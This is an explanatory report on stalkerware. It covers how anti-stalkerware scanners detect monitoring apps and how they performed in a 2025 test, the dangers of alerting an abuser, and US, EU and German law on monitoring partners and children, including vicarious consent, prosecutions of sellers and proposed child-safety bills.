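The Coalition Against Stalkerware recommends four detection criteria. The first covers apps that advertise covert spying. The second and third cover apps that can track people or transmit sensitive data without the person's continuous consent or knowledge. The fourth covers apps that make secret monitoring easier, for example by hiding, using a false name, demanding extra privileges or resisting removal.

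An openly sold parental control app can meet part of the fourth criterion without being secret. For example, most of the store apps that Maier and colleagues tested were hard to remove. But the Coalition's definition excludes software that constantly notifies the phone's owner, so scanner makers have to decide how much weight to give each feature.

In 2019, Kaspersky's *What's wrong with "legal" commercial spyware* distinguished parental control apps from spyware by three signs: they don't hide, they don't switch off antivirus software, and official stores carry them. The third sign is unreliable, since Bark left Google's store but still appears under its own name.

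Fassl, Anell and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti-Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality*, examined two Android scanners and found that one listed the family locator Find My Kids as well-known spyware while the other classified it as safe. Either classification could be right, depending on whose phone the app is on, and no official body settles such cases.

More precise warnings would avoid some of this difficulty. *Towards Stalkerware Detection with Precise Warnings* (Han, Roundy and Tamersoy, 2021) proposes telling users exactly what an app can collect. A plumber who backs up his text messages because his phones keep getting wet would recognize the app from the warning. A woman who had never installed the same app would learn that someone might be reading her texts, but not necessarily her email.

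### How scanners recognize monitoring software

The simplest way to detect monitoring software is to compare each installed app with a list of known products. Some scanners check only the package name, an internal identifier that the developer can change. A file signature is harder to evade because it comes from the app's contents. But scanners that use signatures can still miss a new product, or a new version of an old one, until someone adds its signature to the list.

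Fassl and colleagues reverse-engineered two scanners, Anti Spy Mobile PRO and Lookout. Anti Spy Mobile PRO had a list of 494 package names that changed only when the whole app was updated, and mSpy wasn't on it. The scanner did label mSpy "suspicious" because of its permissions, but it gave the private messaging app Signal the same label. Lookout downloaded new lists from its maker's servers and correctly identified all three monitoring apps in the test. Both versions date from 2020, so the current products may work differently.

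Behavioral detection looks at what an app does. An ordinary security app can see little of this because Android keeps apps separate from one another. Google can see more because it controls the operating system. Google (2024) introduced live threat detection, which analyzes how apps use sensitive permissions and interact with other apps. The feature started on Pixel phones and focused first on stalkerware. It can catch apps that stay inactive for a while to avoid suspicion. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) reports that Google is adding warnings about apps that forward text messages or misuse the accessibility service to cover the screen.

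An app's behavior, like its code, doesn't reveal consent. Security companies also run apps automatically in their laboratories to see what they do, but stalkerware can evade these tests even if it wasn't designed to. Han and colleagues explain that it often sends nothing until someone sets up an account, so an automated test may detect no spying.

TinyCheck and SpyGuard, a later tool based on it, check a phone's internet traffic for connections to known surveillance servers, so there is no scanner on the phone for a partner to notice. They miss any server that isn't on their lists and can't detect an app that sends nothing during the test.

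Han and colleagues used machine learning to read apps' descriptions in online stores, because stalkerware, unlike ordinary spyware, has to advertise its functions to buyers. They labeled descriptions by hand, trained a model called Dosmelt on them and ran it on more than a million other apps. They then checked its highest-confidence predictions and used the corrections to train it again. In tests, Dosmelt's AUC, the chance that it scores a random stalkerware app above a random harmless one, was as high as 96%.

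Dosmelt found 246 apps that the researchers confirmed by hand as stalkerware, a term they used broadly enough to include many dual-use apps. Fewer than 3% of these were already on the Coalition's shared threat list, so Dosmelt can find apps that other methods miss. It also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, it could mistake a typing tutor for a program that records everything someone types because the description contains the word "keystrokes". The researchers evaluated it only in English, and it works best on apps that have appeared in Google's store, but most stalkerware now comes from vendors' own websites. A developer could also remove the telltale words from an app's description, but then buyers who search for those words might not find the app.

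### The test of September 2025

*Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025), by the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives and EFF, is the most recent dedicated test. The testers bought the most expensive version of each of 17 popular stalkerware apps and installed each on a Samsung phone running Android 15, following the vendor's instructions. They then tried 13 security products one after another, running up to three scans with each. A product got credit if any scan produced a clear warning.

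| Stalkerware apps found, out of 17 | Detection rate | Security products |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | Malwarebytes |
| 16 | 94% | Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky, McAfee |
| 15 | 88% | Avast, Avira, F-Secure |
| 14 | 82% | Norton, Sophos |
| 11 | 65% | G Data |
| 10 | 59% | Trend Micro |
| 9 | 53% | Google Play Protect |

AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Detection Test 2025* also considered how clearly each product labeled what it found, but the percentages don't reflect this. A few products used words such as "spyware" or "this app can spy on you", but most showed only a general message such as "Threat detected". Six years after Kaspersky changed its label, a woman could still get a correct warning without learning that someone was probably watching her.

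Play Protect's low score is hard to interpret. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *EFF and AV-Comparatives* says that the installation instructions often included switching Play Protect off, and that this would explain the result. AV-Comparatives doesn't say whether the testers switched it back on before scoring it. But Play Protect probably misses some products even when running, since Maier and colleagues found that it missed three of the eight sideloaded apps that matched TinyCheck's list. A woman whose partner has followed the vendor's instructions can't rely on it to warn her.

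With only 17 apps in the test, each one changes a product's score by about six percentage points. Malwarebytes detected one more app than each of four competitors, which doesn't show that it is better. It detected eight more than Play Protect, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The samples were also popular products, which security companies have the most reason to know about. Kaspersky detected 195 different stalkerware apps in 2023, and scanners may do worse on the obscure ones. AV-Comparatives doesn't name the 17 apps, because abusers could use the names to choose one that a particular scanner misses.

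The order of installation also matters. The testers installed the scanner after the stalkerware, as a woman might if she became suspicious. If she already had a scanner, her partner could switch it off or set it to ignore his app. One of the 17 stalkerware apps stopped Norton's product from working properly.

### How the results have changed

AV-Comparatives and EFF first tested ten Android security products against 20 stalkerware apps in November 2019. The products detected between 30% and 95% of the apps, according to SoS-VO's *Stalkerware Detection Rates Are Improving Across Antivirus Products*, a summary on a cybersecurity research site. When the testers repeated the test in May 2020, nine of the ten products detected between 75% and 95%. No Windows product detected more than 70% of the stalkerware in November, but all detected at least 70% in May, and four detected all the stalkerware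 in the test.

The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Antiviruses Detect Stalkerware More Effectively Than Before* describes one selection of apps for both rounds of testing. If the second round reused the first round's samples, its results show that companies got better at detecting those apps, but not how well they would have detected unfamiliar ones.

AV-Comparatives tested ten products again for its *Android Stalkerware Test 2021*. EFF reports that G Data found every sample that year and that the next-best products found 80% to 85%. AV-TEST, a separate German laboratory, tested 18 products against 29 stalkerware apps for *Stopped in its Tracks*, published on July 20, 2021. Antiy, Bitdefender and Trend Micro found all the apps, ESET and Kaspersky missed one each, and Play Protect found 31%.

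The tests used different samples, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the rankings have changed a great deal. G Data came first in 2021 but detected 65% in 2025, and Trend Micro fell from a perfect score at AV-TEST to 59%. Malwarebytes, the winner in 2025, found no more than 85% in the 2021 test by AV-Comparatives. A good result from several years ago is therefore weak evidence that a scanner works well today.

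No laboratory appears to have published a dedicated stalkerware test in 2026. MRG Effitas' *Android 360 Degree Assessment Programme* (2026) tests security apps against Android malware in general, so a high score doesn't show that a product detects stalkerware.

### Are there fewer products to detect?

EFF believes that the stalkerware market has consolidated. Several brands were the same software under different names, and the testers counted identical files as one product. *WARNE* (Mangeard, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar pattern earlier, tracing 80 stalkerware apps with working websites to 50 unique apps, including Cocospy, which had seven sites.

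Galperin suggests the market has shrunk because action by American regulators has made the business less attractive and because abusers have switched to cheap Bluetooth trackers to follow someone's location. Both explanations are plausible, though EFF says it can't be certain. The fall from 20 tested products in 2021 to 17 in 2025 is weak evidence of a shrinking market by itself, because the testers chose popular apps rather than counting them all. Fewer products also needn't mean fewer victims, since the remaining sellers may have gained customers. But consolidation should help antivirus companies, because one signature can detect every brand that uses the same file.

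### When a warning puts someone in danger

In the earlier example, Tom's software copies Laura's messages. If it also takes screenshots, he could see a warning on her phone before she has decided what to do. If her scanner reacts while he is installing the software, he will be holding the phone and, as Han and colleagues point out, would probably remove the scanner.

The Coalition Against Stalkerware therefore advises security companies to send installation warnings through a separate channel, such as email, and to prevent anyone from adding stalkerware to a list of safe apps. None of the 13 products in the 2025 test used a separate channel. An emailed warning would help Laura only if Tom couldn't also read her email.

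Removing the software is also risky, because Tom would notice that her messages had stopped arriving. Kaspersky warns that the consequences can range from a worse quarrel to physical violence. Yet most of the products in the 2025 test recommended immediate removal without mentioning any danger. Only Kaspersky's included a warning, and an earlier version that AV-TEST examined in 2021 had also recommended immediate removal.

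Support organizations advise planning for safety before removing anything. AV-Comparatives, whose guidance builds on the Coalition's, recommends starting from a device the abuser can't monitor and getting help from a domestic violence organization. Laura's plan might include where she could stay and whom she would call if Tom became violent. Until the plan is ready, she could leave the software running and use a friend's phone to contact a lawyer. Leaving it running gives Tom more time to read her other messages, so she and her adviser have to weigh that harm against the danger of alerting him.

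Waiting to remove stalkerware can also preserve evidence. Mangeard and colleagues built a tool that searches a phone for traces of whoever set up the stalkerware. In 20 of the 30 apps they tested, it found data about the abuser or the stalkerware company, such as account logins. Deleting the app or resetting the phone could destroy this evidence. AV-TEST advises anyone who wants to press charges to keep the phone with the stalkerware still on it.

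### Why a clean scan isn't enough

Lookout displayed a permanent notification that "everything is OK" when Fassl and colleagues tested it. A security app can correctly report that it found no dangerous software while the user's partner reads her email on his laptop. Support workers in the German survey reported stalkerware so rarely that even a perfect scanner would have found nothing in most cases of abuse involving technology.

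iPhone owners can't run this kind of scan at all, because Apple doesn't allow apps that claim to scan for viruses or malware. The tests above therefore offer no guidance on monitoring through an iPhone's cloud backup.

Anyone worried about monitoring also needs to check which devices are signed in to their accounts, who can see their location and where their phone saves backups. Changing these settings requires the same caution as deleting an app.

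## When is monitoring a child or partner legal in the United States?

In the United States, a parent who openly monitors a young child's messages to protect the child is usually acting legally, but someone who secretly copies a spouse's messages is probably committing a federal crime. In cases between these two, legality depends on how the software gets the messages, why the parent wants them and which state the family lives in. The seller's liability is separate from the user's, so either may break the law even if the other does not.

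### Intercepting a message and reading an old one

The main federal law is the Wiretap Act. Section 2511, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (U.S. Code, 2023), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a call, an electronic message or a private spoken conversation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and victims can sue for damages. It is also a crime to use or disclose the contents of a communication if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was illegally intercepted.

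Federal law generally allows interception if one party to the conversation has agreed to it beforehand. Tom could therefore record his own calls with Laura. He can't consent to the copying of her chats with her sister, because he isn't part of them, and paying for the phone or being married to Laura doesn't change that. In 1974, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit exempted wiretaps within the marital home because it doubted that Congress had meant to intervene in domestic conflicts. However, *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a Sixth Circuit decision, lists four federal appeals courts, including the Sixth Circuit, that took the opposite view.

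Most appeals courts apply the Wiretap Act only when a message is copied during transmission, and monitoring software can do this. In *Luis v. Zang* (2016), a man had been chatting online with a married woman whose husband had secretly installed WebWatcher on her computer. The Sixth Circuit let the man sue WebWatcher's maker because he had plausibly alleged that the program copied messages as they traveled. Laura's sister might therefore have a claim too, even though nobody touched her phone.

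Other methods of copying are harder to classify. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal court in California dismissed a wiretap charge against a man who had attached a keystroke recorder to a computer, because the device recorded signals passing only from the keyboard to the computer. If an app reads chats off the screen through Android's accessibility service, a court could call that interception, or it could decide that the message had already arrived and so was not intercepted.

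Someone who reads last month's texts on a partner's phone probably isn't intercepting them under the federal Wiretap Act. Another federal law, the Stored Communications Act, forbids unauthorized access to messages held by a communications service, so signing in to a partner's email without permission could violate it. That Act may not cover messages stored on the phone itself. In *Garcia v. City of Laredo* (2012), a police officer's wife took a dispatcher's phone from an unlocked locker and looked through its texts and photos. The Fifth Circuit held that the Act didn't protect what was stored on the phone.

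The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fills some of this gap by banning unauthorized access to a computer, including a phone, to obtain information. Ownership matters more here than under the Wiretap Act. A husband is usually entitled to use the family laptop, for example, but that doesn't entitle him to guess the password to his wife's account on it.

State laws add further limits. About a dozen, including California's and Washington's, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree before someone records it. In those states, a child's consent, or a parent's on the child's behalf, may not be enough if anyone else in the conversation hasn't agreed.

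Location tracking mostly falls outside the Wiretap Act, because a phone's position doesn't reveal what anyone said. Stalking laws may apply if the tracking is part of a pattern of harassment or intimidation, and some states ban secret tracking directly. Florida prohibits putting a tracking app on another person's property without consent, and presumes that a spouse has withdrawn consent once either spouse files for divorce. The presumption would apply, for example, if a couple shared their locations for a holiday and one of them later filed for divorce.

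### When a parent can consent for a child

A parent who copies a child's chats isn't a party to them, but under the doctrine of vicarious consent, a parent may consent to a recording on the child's behalf. The Wiretap Act doesn't mention this doctrine, which courts developed largely in disputes between divorced parents.

In 1995, Sandra Pollock, a divorced mother in Kentucky, attached a recorder to her bedroom phone and taped her 14-year-old daughter Courtney's calls. She said she feared that Courtney's father was emotionally abusing the girl by pressing her to live with him. On one tape, Courtney and her stepmother talked about killing Sandra's lawyers and a judge. Sandra's lawyer reported the call to a police unit, and the judge withdrew from the case, though the stepmother later said they had obviously been joking.

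The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled that a parent can consent on a child's behalf only if the parent sincerely believes that the child's welfare requires the recording. The parent must also have reasons for that belief that would persuade a sensible outsider. The judges set no age limit, because children mature at different speeds.

The court left a jury to decide whether Sandra met the test, because her motive was disputed. Courtney and her stepmother alleged that Sandra had read in Courtney's diary that the girl had her own lawyer, and had then started taping to hear their confidential calls. If the jury found that Sandra had acted for some reason other than Courtney's welfare, it would also have to consider whether she and her lawyers had illegally used or disclosed the tapes.

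New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, adopted the same test in a much clearer case, *People v Badalamenti* (2016). A father had repeatedly called his former partner's cell phone about their five-year-old son. One call connected, apparently by accident, and he heard her boyfriend threaten to hit the boy 14 times and recorded it on his phone. Police arrested the boyfriend months later over another beating, and prosecutors played the recording at his trial. The Court of Appeals upheld his conviction.

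The New York Court of Appeals ruled that a parent who is "merely curious" about a child's conversations can't consent to recording them on the child's behalf. It said judges must consider the child's age and maturity, and whether the child can make well-reasoned judgments about their own interests. Judges should also keep irrelevant parts of a recording out of the trial, though the parent will already have heard them.

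Judge Stein dissented, arguing that the legislature had created no exception for parents and that judges shouldn't invent one. She warned that the ruling would encourage parents in bitter custody disputes to record each other through their children. *Pollock* arose from such a dispute. The test also leaves parents uncertain, because they may not learn whether a court accepts their reasons until after they have made the recording.

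Some courts reject the doctrine or apply it more narrowly:

| State | What its courts have decided |
|---|---|
| Alabama | The parent must reasonably believe that the other parent is abusing, threatening or intimidating the child (1997 or earlier) |
| West Virginia | A father couldn't consent to a recorder hidden in the mother's house (1994); a 2004 ruling found no vicarious consent exception in the state's statute |
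| Michigan | An appeals court rejected the doctrine in 1998 |
| Washington | A mother broke the state's privacy law by listening to her 14-year-old's phone call with a boyfriend (2004) |

The Michigan decision is no longer reliable on its own because the state's supreme court sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Pollock*, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Williams* (1999). The doctrine has spread elsewhere, including to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in *Wagner v. Wagner* (1999).

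Before *Pollock*, three other federal appeals courts had protected parents on different grounds. They treated a recorder on a home extension phone as ordinary household use, which the Wiretap Act exempts. That reasoning applies less well to an app that copies a teenager's chats at school.

In *Pollock*, Sandra taped calls for a few weeks, and in *Badalamenti*, the New York father recorded for about 20 minutes. A parent who copies every message indefinitely would find it harder to show that all of the monitoring was necessary.

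### Four families

If a mother gives her nine-year-old son a phone and tells him that she will read his messages, she has a strong position under federal law. He is too young to judge most online risks, and a court would probably accept that some supervision serves his interests. Time limits and web filters raise fewer legal problems because they needn't copy anyone's conversations. Her position is weaker if she secretly reads his chats just out of curiosity, or if she records his calls in a state that requires everyone's consent.

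A 17-year-old girl is still a minor, so vicarious consent remains possible, but her parents need better reasons than they would for a younger child. If they have seen messages in which a 35-year-old man arranges to meet her at a hotel, a court may accept that they had to read the rest. A general worry about boys or grades is a much weaker reason, because she can probably make many of her own decisions about whom to talk to. Once she turns 18, her parents can no longer consent for her, even if they still own the phone.

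Tom can't use the doctrine because Laura is an adult. If his software intercepts her messages without the consent of anyone in the conversation, he violates the Wiretap Act, and he may also break computer-access and stalking laws. The app's maker calls it parental control software, but that makes no difference. If Laura had freely agreed to the monitoring, the federal interception offense generally wouldn't apply, but agreement that Tom obtained by threatening her should carry little weight.

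A father who uses his daughter's phone to monitor his former wife is in a position much like Sandra Pollock's. He might be able to consent on his daughter's behalf to recording a call in which her mother threatens her, but he couldn't lawfully record calls to learn about the mother's new boyfriend or her plans for the custody hearing. Vicarious consent covers only conversations the child takes part in. If the app switches on the phone's microphone and records the mother's call to her lawyer while the girl sleeps in the next room, that consent wouldn't cover the recording.

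The father's right to track the phone's location can also depend on the state. Under Florida's tracking law, parents who live apart and share custody must both consent before either puts a tracking app on the child's phone.

### Why sellers are harder to convict

Section 2512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code applies to sellers. It bans making, distributing, selling, advertising or possessing a device if the person knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Software can count as a device.

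The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, an archived guide for prosecutors, explains that the ban also covers advertising that promotes a device for secret interception. Prosecutors can therefore rely on how a company advertises its product as well as how the product works.

Marketing to parents makes both approaches harder. A vendor can argue that its app is primarily useful for supervising children, which is often lawful, and that jealous husbands are misusing it. It can also say that the icon is hidden to stop teenagers from deleting the app. These arguments don't settle the matter, because section 2512 applies to products primarily useful for secret interception and makes no exception for those aimed at children. But a prosecutor has to persuade a jury that the seller knew, or had reason to know, that secret interception was the product's primary use.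 Hidden text advertising the app to spouses, like mSpy's, would be valuable evidence of that knowledge.

Prosecutors had an easier case against the maker of StealthGenie because the app could intercept calls and messages, and its business plan listed people who suspected a partner of cheating as a target market. The company's chief executive, Hammad Akbar, pleaded guilty in November 2014 to selling and advertising an interception device. The court sentenced him to time served, fined him $500,000 and ordered him to give the government the app's source code. The Justice Department called it the first criminal conviction for advertising and selling a spyware app for phones.

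The next known conviction of this kind came more than 11 years later. Bryan Fleming ran pcTattletale until a hacker broke into it in 2024. The Michigan company's software recorded what appeared on a phone or computer screen. Federal investigators, who had been looking into the business since 2021, accused Fleming of knowingly helping customers spy on adults who hadn't consented. He pleaded guilty in federal court in San Diego in January 2026.

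Both cases ended in guilty pleas, so no jury considered the parental control defense. Both also involved evidence that the seller wanted customers who spied on partners. A company that doesn't court such customers, and leaves them to find its product through neutral searches, would be harder to convict.

### Regulators' orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false promises about security. It doesn't need to show that an app is primarily useful for spying.

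In 2019, the FTC brought its first case against a maker of stalking apps, Retina-X, which sold MobileSpy, PhoneSheriff and TeenShield. The agency alleged that the company had failed to protect the data it collected and to ensure that buyers used its apps for legitimate purposes. Under the settlement, Retina-X could sell monitoring apps only if buyers stated in writing that they would use them for a legitimate purpose, such as monitoring a child or an employee. Each app also had to show an icon with its name, and only a parent who had installed the app on a child's phone could remove the icon.

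These conditions have the same loophole as Google's exception for parental control apps, since Tom could declare that Laura's phone belonged to his daughter and then remove the icon.

The FTC went further in 2021, when it banned Support King, the company behind the SpyFone app, and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. It also ordered them to delete the data they had collected illegally and notify the owners of monitored phones. In 2025, Zuckerman asked the agency to cancel or loosen the order, arguing that its security requirements imposed unnecessary costs on his other businesses. The FTC refused that December.

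In a 2023 settlement with New York's attorney general, Patrick Hinchy and 16 of his companies, which had promoted apps such as Highster Mobile and PhoneSpector, agreed to pay $410,000 and to change the apps so that they alert the owners of monitored phones. Citizen Lab found that Highster Mobile had openly recommended its software for catching cheating partners, a purpose for which it is much less useful if the partner is alerted.

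### Laws that would give parents more oversight

Regulators have restricted secret monitoring, but Congress has been considering bills that would give parents more control. On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the bill would require new parental controls for online games, messaging and AI chatbots. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that it would block private messaging for children under 13.

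Several senators object that the bill leaves out a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to prevent certain harms to children. The ACLU's *Oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act)* (2026) warns of significant privacy risks and censorship. A Senate committee approved its own bill in August, but the two chambers still had to work out their differences, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

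Sammy's Law would affect monitoring software more directly. It is named after Sammy Chapman, a 16-year-old who died of fentanyl poisoning after a dealer contacted him through social media and delivered pills to his home. The bill would require the largest social media companies to open children's accounts to outside safety software. An app like Bark could then receive messages directly from the platform instead of copying them from the phone.

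The U.S. Senate's *Sammy's Law* (2026) defines a child as someone under 17. Parents could authorize the software for a child under 13, but children aged 13 to 16 would have to authorize it themselves. Since most large platforms don't admit children under 13, the teenager would usually decide. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sammy's Law*, as introduced, either a child or a parent could grant access.

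The platform would have to let the software receive new data at least hourly. The software's maker could tell parents only what they need to know about 14 kinds of risk, including suicide, eating disorders, drug use, harassment and sexual abuse. One of the 14 is anxiety, which could cover much of ordinary teenage life. The maker would have to register with the FTC, pass a yearly independent audit and delete most data within five days, and it couldn't sell the data.

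The Senate version also covers encrypted messages, which the platform can't read. The platform would have to let the child or parent add the safety software as a recipient, without weakening the encryption for anyone else. A friend who thought he was writing only to Sammy would also be sending his messages to a software company, though only Sammy had agreed to it.

Sammy's father believes that the law would have saved his son. Knowles (2026) reports in *Britt pushes bipartisan Sammy's Law to give parents new online safety tools* that supporters argue parents would learn of dangers without getting unrestricted access to private messages. That is an advantage over apps that copy everything on a phone, and it might draw some parents away from sideloaded products that need deep access to the device. To save Sammy, however, the software would have had to recognize the dealer's messages in time,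 and a boy who was buying pills might have refused to authorize it.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objects in *Parents Should Have Control Over Their Kids' Privacy Online* that commercial software makers would gain access to everything a teenager does on the service. NetChoice's members would have to build and maintain that access, so they have an interest in opposing it. In *Human Rights Concerns on 18 Bills in House CMT Kids Safety Hearing* (2025), the digital rights group Fight for the Future also worries about moving sensitive data between companies, and fears that a politicized FTC could use registration to favor companies with certain views.

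The five-day limit on keeping data addresses part of the privacy objection, but it would not cover extracts sent to a parent, which would include the child's most sensitive messages. The company would keep those until the child turned 17, unless the child or parent who authorized the software asked for their deletion or the company lost its registration.

The bill also partly addresses custody disputes. A software company would lose access once it was notified that the parent who authorized it had lost legal rights over the child, or that a court had made a temporary custody arrangement. Until the company was notified, a father could keep receiving alerts about his daughter's conversations with her mother.

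The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved Sammy's Law by 36 votes to 16 in March 2026, according to its *Full Committee Markup Recap*. In July, Senator Katie Britt was still urging Congress to pass it. The Senate version would override state laws requiring the same kind of access, such as one proposed in the Texas Legislature in 2025.

### Do AI summaries change the law?

Summarizing an illegally intercepted message with AI doesn't make the interception legal. The Wiretap Act defines a message's "contents" to include any information about its substance or meaning, so a two-line summary of Laura's chat with her sister should count too. If Tom knows that his software intercepted the chat illegally, acting on the summary or sending the chat to an AI company could each be a further offense.

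The AI company's legal position is less clear. It may only process text for the monitoring app, as a company that rents out servers does, or it may also use the messages to train its models. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called companies' customer service lines sued Google because its AI had analyzed their calls. A federal court in California let the case proceed under the state's wiretap law, partly because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its own products. A court could apply the same reasoning to a monitoring app's AI supplier, though customer service calls differ from a child's chats and the ruling came early in the case.

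AI raises a new question for parents about how far vicarious consent extends. A mother may have good reason to let an app check her son's messages for threats, but no comparable reason to let an AI company keep them for training. AI could also help her meet the test for vicarious consent. Seeing only one threatening message is less intrusive than reading the whole conversation, so she could more easily argue that the monitoring was necessary. A daily summary of everything her son says to his friends would be harder to justify.

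Federal rules on children's privacy already make a similar distinction. Under changes the FTC adopted in 2025, an online service covered by the rules must get a parent's separate consent before disclosing the personal information of a child under 13 to another company, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated that disclosure to train AI isn't integral. Sending a message to a language model to produce a summary the parent requested is probably integral. The rules don't protect a 15-year-old, and a parent's consent doesn't cover the child's friends.

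Sammy's Law would leave it unclear whether makers of safety software may send data to outside AI suppliers. Under the Senate text, passing data to a company that processes it for the software's maker doesn't count as selling it, but such companies aren't on the list of those to whom the maker may disclose data. Congress may have meant to allow these transfers, but a strict reading could force each maker to run its own AI.

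## How do other countries treat it?

Secretly copying a partner's messages can be a crime in Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Taiwan. The law in these countries is much less clear about parents who secretly monitor a child. Several of them also restrict the sale of spying tools, but known cases against sellers are rare.

| Place | Secretly monitoring a partner | Secretly monitoring a child | Selling the software | Known cases |
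|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Must be a crime by June 2027 if serious harm is likely | Can be legitimate | No general ban, but vendors have data protection duties | No known fine against a stalkerware vendor |
| Germany | Often a crime, with disputed gaps | Usually within parents' rights | A crime if the program's purpose is illegal spying | Detectives convicted; listening toys and watches banned |
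| United Kingdom | A crime under several laws | No specific ban, but the child should see a sign | A crime if the seller expects illegal use | A man jailed for listening through a tablet |
| Canada | A crime if he intercepts messages or misuses a device | No clear rule | A crime if the tool is mainly for secret interception | No known conviction of an app seller |
| Australia | A crime, with differences between states | Depends on the state and purpose | Partly restricted | A seller charged in 2022 |
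| Taiwan | A crime, but courts disagree about suspicious spouses | No specific rule | A crime in some circumstances | No known conviction of an app seller |

### The European Union's cyberstalking offense

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024) requires member states to make cyberstalking a crime. Article 6 defines this as intentionally using technology to keep a person under repeated or continuous surveillance, without their consent or legal authorization, to track or monitor their movements and activities. The surveillance must also be likely to cause serious harm. Each country must set a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison.

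The directive's introduction names stalkerware, along with stolen passwords, keystroke recorders and smart home devices. This breadth is useful because the German support workers in the survey described earlier saw far more abuse through accounts and unlocked phones than through stalkerware. The offense doesn't require secrecy, so Tom could still be guilty if Laura knows about his software but has never agreed to it. Article 6 doesn't specify whether her agreement counts if he frightened her into giving it.

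Courts should decide whether serious harm is likely by asking whether such conduct would typically cause it, so Laura wouldn't have to wait until Tom had hurt her. But a man who looks up his girlfriend's location twice out of curiosity might fall below the threshold, unless his country chooses a stricter law, which the directive allows.

The directive doesn't ban monitoring software, but it requires countries to punish people who help someone commit cyberstalking. That could include a seller who knowingly assists a customer, though knowledge is much harder to show when the company says it thought the customer was a parent.

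Braschi (2025), in *The new EU Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence*, explains that the EU has only limited powers over criminal law and based the offense in Article 6 on its power over computer crime. The article therefore covers the controlling surveillance typical of partner abuse but leaves many other forms of stalking, such as a man following his former wife on foot, to national law.

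The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, addressed such surveillance in *Buturugă v. Romania* (2020). A woman complained that her former husband had got into her online accounts and copied private conversations and photos. The Court found that the Romanian authorities had failed to investigate properly, and recognized this kind of intrusion as a form of domestic violence. The ruling was against the state and didn't convict the husband, but it means that police in countries under the Court's authority can't dismiss such a complaint as a private dispute.

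Member states have until June 14, 2027 to put the directive into national law, except Denmark, which isn't bound by it. The European Commission repeated the deadline in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for urgent action as one in three women face violence* (2026). Some countries are still drafting their laws. Luxembourg's justice minister presented a bill in June, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Presents Draft Law to Combat Cyberviolence* (2026), but a law on cyberviolence won't necessarily cover everything in Article 6. Germany's government approved its own bill in October.

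### Data protection and AI law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, but it doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, a mother who checked whether her son had reached school might have to give him a formal privacy notice. But Tom could also claim the exemption by arguing that he was only dealing with a household matter.

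The EU's highest court has read the exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man put up a camera to protect his home after attacks on it. The court held that his recording wasn't purely personal because the camera also filmed the street. Laura could use the case to argue that copying her sister's and colleagues' messages goes beyond Tom's household. He could answer that he never left his own home or showed the messages to anyone. The court doesn't seem to have decided a case about a partner's phone, so Laura would be unwise to rely on the GDPR alone.

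The exemption doesn't protect the company that supplies the software. A vendor that only stores data on a customer's behalf must still keep it secure. If it also uses the data for its own purposes, it needs a legal basis and generally has to inform the people concerned. Maier and colleagues found that mSpy sent the monitored phone's location to an analytics company. It would be hard to describe that as just storing messages for Tom.

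The GDPR can apply to companies outside the EU if they offer services to people there or monitor their behavior. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. After a serious leak, the company responsible for the data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours and warn the people at high risk. These duties address many of the faults found in monitoring companies, including missing privacy policies. But there seems to be no published GDPR fine against a stalkerware vendor, and regulators may struggle to collect one from a company that hides its owners or operates abroad.

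The EU's AI Act adds little because it doesn't ban consumer monitoring apps or list them as a high-risk use of AI, and it exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. A father who asks an app to summarize his daughter's chats therefore has no duties under the Act.

The Act regulates emotion recognition only when a system infers feelings from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. BrightCanary's mood labels come from written messages, so they would not be covered. An app that judged a girl's mood from the sound of her voice messages could count as high-risk and have to meet far stricter requirements, even though parents would learn much the same thing from it.

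### Germany: breaking in is clearer than watching

Section 202a of Germany's Criminal Code, on data spying, punishes people who get past a security measure to reach data not meant for them. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Other sections cover intercepting data in transit and secretly recording private speech. A person who guessed someone else's phone passcode and installed a monitoring app would probably violate section 202a. If the phone's owner had once shared the code, the person could argue that there was no security to overcome.

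In July 2026, the German government told the Left Party, in reply to its questions, that national law already punished everything covered by Article 6 (Bundesregierung, *Zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/1385 zur Bekämpfung von Gewalt gegen Frauen*, 2026).

The Neue Richter\*innenvereinigung, an association of judges and prosecutors, disagrees. Its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung des zivilrechtlichen und strafrechtlichen Schutzes* (2026) argues that current law punishes the surveillance itself only in exceptional cases. Section 202a covers Tom getting into the phone, but not the months he then spends following Laura's movements.

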